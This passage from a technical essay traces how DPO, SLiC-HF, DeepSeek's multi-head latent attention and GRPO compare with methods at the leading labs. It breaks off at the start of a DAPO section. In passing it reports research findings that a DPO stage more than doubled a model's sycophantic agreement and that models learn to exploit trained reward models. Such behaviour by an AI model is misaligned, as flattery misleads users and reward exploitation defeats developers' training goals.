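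The example is extreme, because real language models give every answer some probability and DPO training starts from the frozen copy. But Xu and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem in a small simulation, where DPO raised the probability of one unrated answer from 0.11 to 0.23.

PPO also did better in their experiments with language models. On a dialogue dataset, using Llama 2 models with seven billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and rated the rest as ties. The gap was much wider on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. There, a model with 34 billion parameters solved 15.2% of the test problems after ordinary fine-tuning, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO.

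The zero should be treated with caution because Xu and colleagues noticed that the DPO model was writing meaningless fragments of code, so the training had broken down altogether. Meta's extra loss term exists partly to prevent such failures, and a developer who saw this result would fix the run before drawing conclusions about the method. Programming problems also come with tests that check answers automatically, which gives PPO an accurate reward for any new program the model writes, while human preferences are much less reliable.

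Xu and colleagues also helped explain why DPO had looked so good in earlier academic work. A basic version of PPO cut their 34-billion-parameter model's success rate on introductory programming problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, but PPO with larger batches and two other adjustments raised it to 44.4%. Many academic comparisons may therefore have tested DPO against a badly tuned PPO. The leading labs had the most experience with PPO, so they were the least likely to have this problem and had the least to gain from a method that avoided it.

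### Fixed data or a faulty formula?

DPO differs from PPO in two ways. It uses a different loss, and it learns from a fixed set of answers instead of new ones that the model writes during training. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind isolated the second difference. They used one loss, closely related to DPO's, and changed only where the answers came from. The offline version used answers from a fixed dataset. In the online version, the current model wrote new answers, and a preference model trained on the same dataset judged them.

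Online training outperformed offline training on all four datasets. Its answers were generally better at a given KL divergence from the starting model, and its best results were also higher. The researchers tried many settings for offline training but only one set for online training, so careless tuning of the offline version doesn't explain the gap.

The most obvious explanations, that the fixed dataset covered too few possible answers or that its answers weren't good enough, didn't account for the difference, which persisted in larger models. A dataset whose answers resembled those of the model at the start of training did help. Oddly, the offline models were better at telling which of two answers people would prefer but worse at writing good ones.

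This result counts more against training on old data than against DPO's formula, because a developer can apply a DPO-style loss to fresh answers. Xu and colleagues tested such an approach on a safety dataset. A model trained with ordinary DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time, and further fine-tuning on safe examples before DPO raised this to 71.8%. They then had the model write new answers, ranked them with a reward model and repeated DPO four times. This raised the rate to 99.9%, slightly above PPO's 99.5%. However, the answers were much less helpful than PPO's, and repeated DPO solved only 3.2% of the CodeContests problems.

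Meta's six rounds fall between the two extremes. The data stayed fixed within a round, but it came from recent models, so it resembled Llama 3's own output. This probably explains part of the disagreement between Meta and the academic studies. Speed may explain more of it, since generating answers during training is very slow for a model with 405 billion parameters.

The online variants also reduce DPO's main advantage. A developer who wants fresh answers has to generate them and have people or a reward model judge them, so the pipeline looks much like RLHF with a different loss. Tang and colleagues did not use state-of-the-art models, so their study doesn't settle what works best at the frontier. But it shows that researchers at one leading lab had examined methods like DPO closely and found a serious weakness in how most people used them.

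### A middle stage in open recipes

By 2025, DPO had become one of several steps in the best-documented training methods. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its full training methods, trained its Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 models in three stages after pre-training: fine-tuning on example answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

DPO's purpose also changed. Developers had used it mainly to make answers more pleasing or less harmful, but *Olmo 3* (2025) describes it as a way to make the model more capable than it can become by imitating examples. Its developers found that training the model to copy some of their good answers no longer improved it, so they paired these answers with considerably worse ones and trained on the contrast. The idea, called delta learning, is that the difference in quality between the two answers matters more than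 the quality of either.

A DPO stage can have side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often models agree with users to please them. In the seven-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, the rate more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed high after reinforcement learning. The delta-learning pairs caused a larger increase than pairs judged by GPT-4.1. DPO can thus strongly affect a model's final behaviour even when it is only one part of training.

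These recipes show that DPO remained useful in 2026 to developers who also used reinforcement learning, but not that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic includes a similar stage in its training. Lambert describes DPO as one of several interchangeable methods in a longer loop of feedback and training. If he is right, a leading lab could add it to one model and drop it from the next without any visible change in the product.

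### Google had a close relative in the same month

In May 2023, the month of the DPO paper, Google researchers published their own way to avoid PPO. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, trained a language model to give preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones. For a preferred answer w, a rejected answer l and an example answer t, their loss is

max(0, δ − log π(w|x) + log π(l|x)) − λ log π(t|x).

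Once the preferred answer's log-probability exceeds the other's by δ, which Zhao and colleagues set to 1, the first term falls to zero and the pair has no further effect. The second term, weighted by λ, trains the model on example answers to keep it close to its earlier behaviour. SLiC-HF therefore needs no frozen copy of the model during training. Zhao and colleagues calculated that it needs a quarter as much memory for model weights as PPO.

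The simplest version of SLiC-HF trains directly on people's choices with no reward model, just as DPO does. On the same kind of Reddit summaries the Stanford group used, it raised a model's win rate against human-written summaries from 45% to 83%, according to a ranking model. But its summaries grew longer as training continued, and the researchers had to choose when to stop. They got steadier results when the model generated new summaries and the ranking model selected the better ones. That version had a win rate of 86%, though the same ranking model was used both to supply the training pairs and to judge the outcome.

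In a more independent comparison, human judges preferred summaries from Google's 770-million-parameter model to those from OpenAI's six-billion-parameter PPO model 66% of the time. But Google's summaries were longer. When the researchers compared summaries of similar length, the two models did about equally well, even though OpenAI's was almost eight times as large.

For an engineer who wants to train on preferences without PPO, SLiC-HF and DPO do much the same job. But Google's SLiC-HF loss compares raw probabilities, while DPO compares each answer's probability with its probability under the frozen copy of the model, and only DPO follows exactly from the RLHF objective. Zhao and colleagues built SLiC-HF on an earlier Google method that ranked answers by their similarity to a reference text, so Google was already working on learning from preferences without reinforcement learning before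 DPO appeared. The Stanford paper may still have given Google a better formula.

SLiC-HF reports good results from experiments on T5 models, which were research models by 2023, and makes no claim about the chatbots that Google was selling. Those results don't show that the team in charge of Google's main product secretly adopted the method.

There is less evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic. No employee of either company appears to have stated publicly that their company had a method like DPO before May 2023. Xu and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT and Claude were produced using PPO, but they had no inside knowledge, and for Claude they cited only the chatbot's web address. Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, a newsletter article from late 2023, complained that employees of both companies relied more on experiment than on clear recipes and seldom shared even what they understood.

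Someone at OpenAI could have found DPO earlier. The formula for the optimal model was public, the company had worked on RLHF for years, and the remaining algebra takes about a page. But its researchers already had a working PPO system, so they had less reason to look for an alternative than a university group that could barely run one.

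## Who adopted DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention?

Multi-head latent attention, or MLA, shrinks the KV cache by storing one short vector per token, from which the model can recover every head's key and value. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023, introduced MLA with its V2 model in May 2024. Developers in China, France and India have since built it into open-weight models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not announced that they use it, and the open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025 use an older method from Google.

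DeepSeek was not a leading lab in May 2024, so MLA counts as an outside technique, but the company was well funded. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, a report from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, put its hardware spending at well over $500 million and reported that MLA took a whole team several months to develop.

### Why the cache limits how much a chip can serve

The chips that run a language model have to hold its weights and the cache of every conversation in progress. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper from DeepSeek, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 kilobytes of cache per token, while DeepSeek-V3, which uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), needs 70. If the weights leave 240 gigabytes free across a group of chips, that space can hold four conversations of 100,000 tokens each with Llama 3.1 405B, or 34 with DeepSeek-V3.

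The cache also limits speed, because the chips have to read a conversation's whole cache to produce each new token. One pass over the weights can serve many users at once, since they all share the same weights, but every user has a separate cache. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, worked out how the ratio of memory traffic to arithmetic grows when a model with ordinary attention generates text. It grows like

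n/d + 1/b,

where n is the number of tokens in the text, d is the length of each token's vector and b is the number of texts the chip processes together. When the ratio gets close to 1, the processors spend most of their time waiting for memory. Processing more texts together shrinks the second term but does nothing to the first, which represents the keys and values.

### What Google had already published

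Shazeer, who worked at Google, addressed this with *multi-query attention*. Each head keeps its own query, but all the heads share one key and one value per token. Sharing them divides the n/d term by the number of heads.

He tested it on a small translation model with eight heads. The time for each decoding step dropped from 47 to 3.9 milliseconds, while the BLEU score on the development set fell from 26.7 to 26.5. In a separate language-modelling test, perplexity rose from 29.9 to 30.2. Giving the model fewer or smaller heads saved memory too, but raised perplexity to 30.9 or more.

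Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, also at Google, proposed a compromise in *GQA* (2023) called *grouped-query attention*, which divides the heads into groups and gives each group one key and one value. They reported quality close to that of ordinary attention at nearly the speed of multi-query attention. They also gave a recipe for converting a finished model to multi-query attention with 5% of its original pre-training computation, so a developer didn't have to start again. Llama 3.1 405B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B use grouped-query attention.

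### How latent attention works

Google's two methods save memory by making heads share keys and values. MLA lets each head keep its own, but requires all of them to come from the same short vector. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the equations. For a token with vector h, the model computes a compressed vector c, and each head i could then compute its key and value from c:

c = Dh

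kᵢ = Uᵢc

vᵢ = Vᵢc.

D, Uᵢ and Vᵢ are learned matrices. In DeepSeek-V3, h has 7,168 numbers and c has 512. The program stores c and discards the rest.

Rebuilding every key and value from c at each step would cost a great deal of arithmetic, but the program can avoid it. For a query qᵢ,

qᵢ · kᵢ = qᵢ · (Uᵢc) = (Uᵢᵀqᵢ) · c.

The program can therefore apply Uᵢ to the one new query instead of to thousands of stored vectors. Suppose c is the single number 2, Uᵢ multiplies it by (3, 1) to get the key (6, 2), and the query is (1, 4). The score is 1 × 6 + 4 × 2 = 14. Combining the query with (3, 1) first gives 1 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 7, and multiplying that by 2 also gives 14.

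The values work the same way, because a weighted average of the vectors Vᵢc equals Vᵢ times the weighted average of the vectors c. The program therefore needs to apply Vᵢ only once, at the end. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast hardware can generate text, points out that developers can merge the key matrix into the one that produces the queries, and the value matrix into the one that follows attention. In this form, MLA closely resembles multi-query attention because all the heads read the same stored vector, though MLA's vector is longer and each head reads it through its own matrices.

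Rotary position embeddings prevent the first merge because they put a rotation between the query and the key. The rotation depends on the distance between the two tokens, so no single merged matrix works for every distance. DeepSeek left c unrotated and added a separate rotary key of 64 numbers, shared by all heads, to carry the position. Each head adds the scores from the two keys before the softmax. The program caches the rotary key alongside c.

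The table shows what each method stores per token and layer in a model with 128 heads of size 128, as in DeepSeek-V3.

| Method | Contents of the cache | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 128 keys and 128 values of 128 numbers | 32,768 |
| Grouped-query attention, 8 groups | 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers | 2,048 |
| Multi-head latent attention | One vector of 512 numbers and one key of 64 | 576 |
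| Multi-query attention | 1 key and 1 value of 128 numbers | 256 |

MLA's cache is about 57 times smaller than that of ordinary attention and about 3.6 times smaller than that of grouped-query attention with eight groups. The second comparison is more relevant to leading labs, which were unlikely to be using ordinary attention in large models by 2024 because Google had already published alternatives with smaller caches.

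### Where the headline figures came from

DeepSeek announced V2 with a KV cache 93.3% smaller and a maximum generation speed 5.76 times higher than those of its earlier model, DeepSeek 67B. These figures reflect all the changes between the two models, not just multi-head latent attention.

The older model already used grouped-query attention with eight groups. Its 95 layers stored 95 × 2,048 = 194,560 numbers per token, and V2's 60 layers store 60 × 576 = 34,560, which is 82% fewer. DeepSeek also stored V2's cache in about 6 bits per number instead of the usual 16. The ratio of the two caches is then

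(34,560 × 6) / (194,560 × 16) ≈ 6.7%,

which gives the 93.3% saving. MLA accounts for most of it, but fewer layers and coarser rounding contributed too. Patel and colleagues described the 93.3% as a saving "versus standard attention", which is wrong. Against ordinary attention with the same heads, MLA alone would save 98.2%.

The speed figure is even less informative about MLA. V2 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters for each token, while its predecessor, DeepSeek 67B, used all 67 billion. V2 would have generated text faster than DeepSeek 67B with either kind of attention.

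### Does it preserve quality?

DeepSeek's controlled tests in the V2 paper are better evidence than the headline figures. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the architecture of open-weight models, the tests found that grouped-query attention did worse than ordinary attention, while MLA matched it and could do slightly better.

The last result is odd, because computing each token's keys and values from 512 numbers can only restrict what the heads can express. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, suspect that the separate rotary key explains the gain, but they found no experiment that isolated its effect.

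Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, which developed the GLM models, had more trouble with MLA. When they trained with Muon, a newer algorithm for updating a model's parameters, MLA with 576 stored numbers did not match grouped-query attention with eight groups. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that MLA scored 48.9 and grouped-query attention 53.3 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. On HumanEval, a programming test, they scored 33.5 and 38.5. The team then changed Muon to update each head's part of the matrices separately, which raised MLA's scores to 51.8 and 36.7. The team called this a match, though MLA was still slightly behind on these two tests and slightly ahead on reading comprehension.

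MLA also requires more arithmetic to generate text. After the merge, each head compares its query with 576 stored numbers instead of 128. The GLM team concluded that DeepSeek had chosen its number of heads to suit NVIDIA's H800 chip, and that this number was wrong for other hardware. They used a third fewer heads and made each one larger, which kept training computation the same but reduced the computation needed to generate text.

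MLA's single vector is also awkward to divide among chips. With grouped-query attention, a developer can spread eight groups over eight chips, so that each chip stores only one group's key and value, or 256 numbers per token and layer. With MLA, every chip that works on the text needs all 576. Developers can get around this by assigning different conversations to different chips, as *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) did in its tests. In those tests, on eight H100 chips with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, grouped-query attention still outperformed MLA on short texts, because the steps before attention took most of the time.

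All this makes MLA much riskier to adopt than FlashAttention, which produces the same output as the program it replaces. To find out whether MLA suits its models, a lab has to train several models, and a first attempt with the wrong settings could easily make MLA look unsuitable.

### Who adopted it

Raschka lists five models from other developers that use MLA: Kimi K2, GLM-5, Ling 2.5, Mistral Large 3 and Sarvam 105B. All five are open-weight, so anyone can check the list.

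Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 was the first to adopt multi-head latent attention (MLA), in July 2025, 14 months after DeepSeek-V2 introduced it. Kimi K2 used a larger version of DeepSeek's overall design. Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral, followed in December 2025, and GLM-5 in February 2026. Ling 2.5, from China's Ant Group, combines MLA with layers that use a substitute for attention that needs less computation. Raschka attributes the spread of MLA more to the success of V3 and R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, than to V2. The dates fit this explanation, since no developer on his list adopted MLA in the year after its publication.

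The Indian start-up Sarvam used grouped-query attention in its 30-billion-parameter model and MLA in its 105-billion-parameter model. The same team could build both, so MLA's complexity does not explain why the smaller model lacks it. Raschka's colleagues told him that MLA works well only above a certain size, and that grouped-query attention is better, or at least easier to get right, below about 100 billion parameters. This is hearsay, but Sarvam's choice is consistent with it.

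GLM-5 is the best-documented case of a developer adopting MLA, because its report describes the alternative, the problems and the fixes. Zhipu also kept the method in the later GLM-5.2, where *LongStraw* (2026), a paper on training with very long texts, found a compressed vector of 512 numbers, the same size as DeepSeek's.

None of these developers was clearly a leading lab at the time. Zhipu comes closest, but the evidence is its own report that GLM-5 was comparable on average to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 over eight benchmarks the company chose. On the public record, publishing MLA mainly helped developers who were trying to catch up.

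### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have disclosed

OpenAI's gpt-oss models use grouped-query attention with eight groups. Their training data runs to June 2024, the month after DeepSeek published MLA, so OpenAI could probably have read the paper before the main training run began. If so, it either rejected MLA for these models or never seriously considered it.

But OpenAI had less to gain from MLA than most developers. Each gpt-oss head uses only 64 numbers, so a layer stores 2 × 8 × 64 = 1,024 numbers per token. Half the layers attend only to the latest 128 tokens and can discard everything older. On a text of 131,072 tokens, the cache averages about 513 numbers per token per layer, fewer than the 576 in DeepSeek-V3. Replacing grouped-query attention with DeepSeek's version of MLA in every layer would have enlarged the cache. OpenAI could have combined MLA with the 128-token windows and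 cut the cache by almost half, but that would have required extra arithmetic and a less familiar design.

The two gpt-oss models have 21 billion and 117 billion parameters, so neither is far above the size at which Raschka's colleagues prefer grouped-query attention. OpenAI may also have kept its best designs out of models that competitors could inspect. Its decision to leave MLA out of gpt-oss is therefore good evidence that a leading lab could do without MLA in models of this size, but very little evidence about the attention in GPT-5, which OpenAI released the same week.

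Google used other methods to shrink the key-value cache both before and after MLA appeared. PaLM used multi-query attention, and Google's December 2023 report on the first Gemini models gave the same method as an example of their efficient attention. Gemma 3, released in March 2025, uses grouped-query attention and limits attention in most layers to nearby tokens. These examples don't show what later Gemini models use, and Google has disclosed very little about their architecture.

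As with rotary embeddings, there is no documentary evidence for or against Anthropic's use of MLA.

### What Amodei and SemiAnalysis said

Some indirect evidence comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. In it, he called V3 "the real innovation" and praised "particularly innovative improvements" in how it managed the key-value cache. He did not name MLA, but it is the main difference between V3's cache and those of other models.

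Anthropic's chief executive called DeepSeek's work on the cache "innovative", which would be a strange word to choose if Anthropic had been using a close equivalent for years. The remark suggests that at least part of the work was new or unproven to people at Anthropic. Still, it is only a phrase in an essay about export controls, and he may have been praising a competitor's engineering without comparing it with his own company's.

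Amodei was more careful about adoption. He predicted that US labs would soon apply DeepSeek's efficiency gains "to the extent that US labs haven't already discovered them", but he did not say whether they were already using its cache method or would adopt it from DeepSeek. Elsewhere in the essay, he wrote that US companies would reach similar costs through their own progress and not by copying DeepSeek. That claim is about the overall cost of training, so it doesn't rule out borrowing a particular method. He also had some reason to play down borrowing, because he was arguing that DeepSeek's success did not justify relaxing export controls, and saying that American labs depended on Chinese ideas would have weakened his case.

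Patel and colleagues went further, writing that MLA had "caught the eyes of many leading US labs" and predicting that Western labs would copy any published DeepSeek improvement "almost immediately". They named no labs or sources. Their claim carries some weight because SemiAnalysis follows the industry closely and did not treat everything in V3 as new. In the same article, the firm wrote that leading US labs had been training with 8-bit numbers for some time. But labs can be interested in MLA without adopting it, and the mistake about the 93.3% figure is a reason for caution about what the firm wrote on MLA in particular.

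Their prediction has not held up well where outsiders can test it. The gpt-oss models, released six months later, do not use MLA. The article also contains evidence that Google did not need the method to compete on price. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which Google released a month before R1, was cheaper to use than R1 and accepted much longer texts. Patel and colleagues doubted that Google was selling it at cost. The price could be explained by Google's own chips, a smaller model, or an unpublished way of shrinking the cache.

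### What DeepSeek moved to next

DeepSeek itself used MLA in its main models for about two years. The first major change, in V3.2, kept MLA and added DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which reduces the number of earlier tokens that the model reads. A small, cheap component called the lightning indexer first scores every earlier token s for the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σᵢ wᵢ max(0, qᵢ · kₛ).

The sum runs over the indexer's own small heads, which use short queries qᵢ and a single key kₛ for each earlier token. The main attention then reads only the highest-scoring tokens, up to 2,048 in GLM-5.2, which uses the same method. This reduces arithmetic and memory traffic on long texts. It doesn't shrink the cache, because a token the indexer skips now may be needed later.

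Zhipu adopted this method about five months after DeepSeek first released it in September 2025, much faster than it had adopted MLA. One reason is that developers can add the method to a finished model. To do this, the GLM team trained GLM-5 on another 20 billion tokens, compared with 944 billion for DeepSeek's V3.2. The team estimated that the change cut the computation for attention by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long texts. They described the method as lossless, but their own test results were mixed. At 128,000 tokens, the sparse model scored 86.0 on one question-answering test, compared with 79.7 for the original, and 63.0 on another, compared with 66.3.

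With V4, in 2026, DeepSeek replaced MLA. MLA compresses each token separately, so its cache still grows by one entry for every token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of layer that also merge neighbouring tokens:

- **Compressed sparse attention** merges each short run of tokens into one entry by taking a weighted average, with weights that the model computes from the tokens. An indexer then selects the entries to read.
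- **Heavily compressed attention** merges much longer runs and reads all the resulting entries.

*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes the layout of V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model. In 21 layers, an indexer selects up to 512 entries. Another 20 layers read a cache with one entry for every 128 tokens, so a million-token text leaves about 7,800 entries in each. Both kinds of layer also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most and merging them would lose detail.

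All the heads in each layer share one entry, which serves as both key and value. This extends Shazeer's 2019 multi-query attention. DeepSeek calculated that at a million tokens the larger V4 model needs 10% of V3.2's cache, and that the V4 series needs about 2% of the cache of a common grouped-query design. Part of the second saving comes from storing most of the numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a model that uses a revised form of compressed sparse attention in 38 of its 40 layers.

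A leading lab that passed over MLA in 2024 could therefore have moved straight from grouped-query attention to something like V4's design, whether it found the idea itself or read about it. Ideas have also moved from leading labs to DeepSeek. V4 adds a learned term to the softmax's denominator, which lets each head give little weight to every token. DeepSeek cites OpenAI's gpt-oss card and an earlier academic paper for this technique.

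## Did GRPO give the leading labs anything they lacked?

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a version of PPO that works without a value model. DeepSeek published it in February 2024 and used it to train R1, a model released in January 2025 that writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had released its own reasoning model, o1, four months before R1, so at least one leading lab already had the general approach. GRPO could still have let the leading labs train such models with less compute.

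### What the value model does and costs

While a language model writes an answer, PPO's value model, also called the critic, predicts the final reward from the text so far. If the critic predicts 0.3 and the answer earns 1, PPO makes the tokens that led to that reward more likely, whereas if it predicts 0.95, the same reward changes very little. Without these predictions as a baseline, each update depends much more on luck, and training needs far more answers.

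The developer has to train this second large network alongside the model. A common setup uses about 16 bytes of memory per trained parameter to hold the weights, their gradients and the optimizer's running averages. A critic with seven billion parameters adds 112 gigabytes, more than an 80-gigabyte chip can hold. A critic as large as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would add about 10.7 terabytes.

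Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) also pointed out in *DeepSeekMath* that the critic is hard to train because it has to make a prediction at every token, while the reward usually arrives only after the last one. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), long reasoning makes this even harder because the model often corrects mistakes along the way, so the early part of a response is a poor guide to whether the end will be right.

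### How GRPO replaces it

GRPO takes its baseline from the model's other answers to the same question. The model writes G answers, a reward function scores them, and every token in answer i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem four times and gets it right only the first time, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The right answer gets a score of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the other three less likely. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

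The rest of the objective comes from PPO. With ρᵢₜ as the ratio between the current and the earlier probability of token t in answer i, GRPO maximizes the average over questions of

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ { min[ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ] − βDᵢₜ }.

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i. The penalty Dᵢₜ = π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1 compares the token's probability under the frozen copy with its probability under the model in training. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise.

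PPO usually subtracts its penalty from the reward at each token. DeepSeek argued that these penalties add up over the length of an answer and discourage long answers, which would hurt a reasoning model. GRPO instead subtracts the penalty from the training objective.

### DeepSeek's results

Shao and colleagues first tried GRPO on a model with seven billion parameters that they had already fine-tuned on worked solutions. They used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers to each. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH (competition problems). It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on a Chinese test, although the reinforcement learning used only English questions.

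Shao and colleagues compared GRPO with simpler methods, such as fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers, but did not report a comparison with PPO. When the GRPO-trained model answered each question many times, its most common answer was right more often than before, but the chance that at least one answer was right did not improve. They concluded that GRPO had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, and had probably not improved its underlying ability.

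R1-Zero, an experimental model that preceded R1, improved much more. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the pre-trained version of V3, without any worked solutions. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% (71.0% in the first version of the paper). Taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%.

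R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added example solutions, further fine-tuning, and reward models for helpfulness and safety. R1 scored 79.8% on the same test, only slightly more than R1-Zero. Training R1 cost the equivalent of $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025).

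### How much of this came from GRPO?

DeepSeek later ran the comparison between GRPO and PPO that was missing in 2024. The result depended on λ, a PPO setting that controls how much the algorithm relies on the critic. At λ = 1, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. At lower values, a distant reward counts for less and the critic's later predictions count for more. With λ = 0.95, the usual default in open-source programs, the final reward has a weight of 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, in the advantage of a token 100 places earlier.

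On MATH problems, with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 but came close to it at λ = 1. This is only one task and a fairly small model, but DeepSeek had good reason to favor its own algorithm, so its finding that a well-tuned PPO nearly matched GRPO is credible. GRPO's main advantages were that it needed less tuning and no memory or computation for a critic. Labs with plenty of chips and years of experience with PPO had the least to gain from these advantages.

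The rewards mattered a great deal. Shao and colleagues had used a trained reward model in 2024, but R1-Zero got its rewards from simple rules. A program compared the model's final answer to a math problem with the known solution, or ran the model's code against test cases. A second rule rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. DeepSeek avoided trained reward models for these tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit them in long training runs. Even for R1, it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

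The base model mattered at least as much. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models produced no meaningful improvement on AIME. The models' answers grew longer but tended to be repetitive. DeepSeek later applied large-scale reinforcement learning to two of Alibaba's models, with the following results.

| Starting model | Parameters | AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning |
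|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math | 7 billion | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 77.9% |

The three runs differed in more than model size, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size. The smallest model succeeded where DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model had failed, perhaps because Alibaba had specialised it for mathematics. For comparison, Alibaba's fine-tuned version of the smallest model scored 7.9%.

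Liu and colleagues found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that the pre-trained DeepSeek-V3 already wrote passages in which it stopped and reconsidered its work, before the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero. DeepSeek had described this behaviour in R1-Zero as an "aha moment". DeepSeek also acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it said that it had not added them on purpose. V3 may therefore have learned something from a leading lab's models before any training with GRPO.

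### How new was it?

The idea of using a model's other answers as the baseline is at least five years older than R1. REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 1992, raises the probability of each action in proportion to its reward. In 2019, Wouter Kool and colleagues in Amsterdam proposed taking several samples for the same input and comparing each one's reward with the average of the others. This method, REINFORCE leave-one-out or RLOO, gives the advantage

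rᵢ − (1/(G − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ = (G/(G − 1)) (rᵢ − mean(r)).

For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, RLOO gives +1 to the right answer and about −0.33 to each wrong one. GRPO gives +1.73 and −0.58, which are the same numbers multiplied by 1.73. Within one question, the two methods always give the answers the same relative weights. They differ in how much one question counts compared with another, because only GRPO divides by the standard deviation. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the leave-one-out baseline also keeps the advantage estimate unbiased.

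Researchers at Cohere, which was not a leading lab, revived RLOO for language models in the same month that DeepSeek published GRPO. In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian and colleagues argued that PPO is unnecessarily complicated for a pre-trained model. Plain REINFORCE beat PPO in every combination of dataset and model they tried, with win rates 3.2% to 20.3% higher, and RLOO outperformed both PPO and DPO. They trained on human preferences, so their results don't directly show how the methods compare on mathematics. But two groups outside the leading labs had concluded at almost the same time that the critic was unnecessary, which suggests that the idea was not hard to find.

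GRPO also has PPO's clipping, which RLOO lacks, but DeepSeek made little use of it. In the 2024 experiments, Shao and colleagues updated the model only once after each round of answers. The model being updated was therefore the same one that had written the answers, so every ratio ρ was 1 and clipping had no effect. For the first stage of R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set ε to 10. PPO commonly uses 0.2, which stops rewarding an increase once a token's probability has grown by 20%. With ε at 10, that happens only once the probability has grown elevenfold. DeepSeek reported that lower values cut off the learning signal for many tokens and made the model worse.

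GRPO's other parts came largely from OpenAI. OpenAI developed PPO, and John Schulman published the formula for the penalty in a 2020 note while working there. GRPO's main novelty was dividing by the standard deviation within each question, which researchers soon argued was a mistake. DeepSeek's larger contribution was showing that such a simple method could train a 671-billion-parameter model to reason.

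### Corrections from 2025 and 2026

Liu and colleagues identified two biases in GRPO and called their corrected version Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". One bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a model answers two questions 16 times each, getting the first right once and the second right eight times. The division multiplies the first question's signals by about 4.1 and the second's by 2. Very hard and very easy questions therefore count for more than they otherwise would, although questions with an even split give more information. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which makes its advantage the same as RLOO's apart from a constant factor.

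The other bias comes from the factor 1/|oᵢ|, which divides each answer's signal by its length in tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 gets a penalty of 0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.00058 if it has 1,000. The model can therefore reduce the penalty per token by making its wrong answers longer. Among right answers, the same factor favours short ones. Dr. GRPO removes it. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found in tests that models trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer text than models trained only on right ones.

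Some of the extra length in training like R1-Zero's may come from the formula. This casts some doubt on DeepSeek's view that the growing answers were a sign of the model learning to spend more time thinking. Liu and colleagues reported that their correction saved tokens, and that their recipe brought a seven-billion-parameter model to 43.3% on AIME 2024. The correction seems to affect length more than accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that an experiment repeated with the corrected version showed the same pattern of performance as with ordinary GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends the change to developers whose models write longer and longer answers without getting more of them right.

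Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, a project of ByteDance and Tsinghua University, made four changes:

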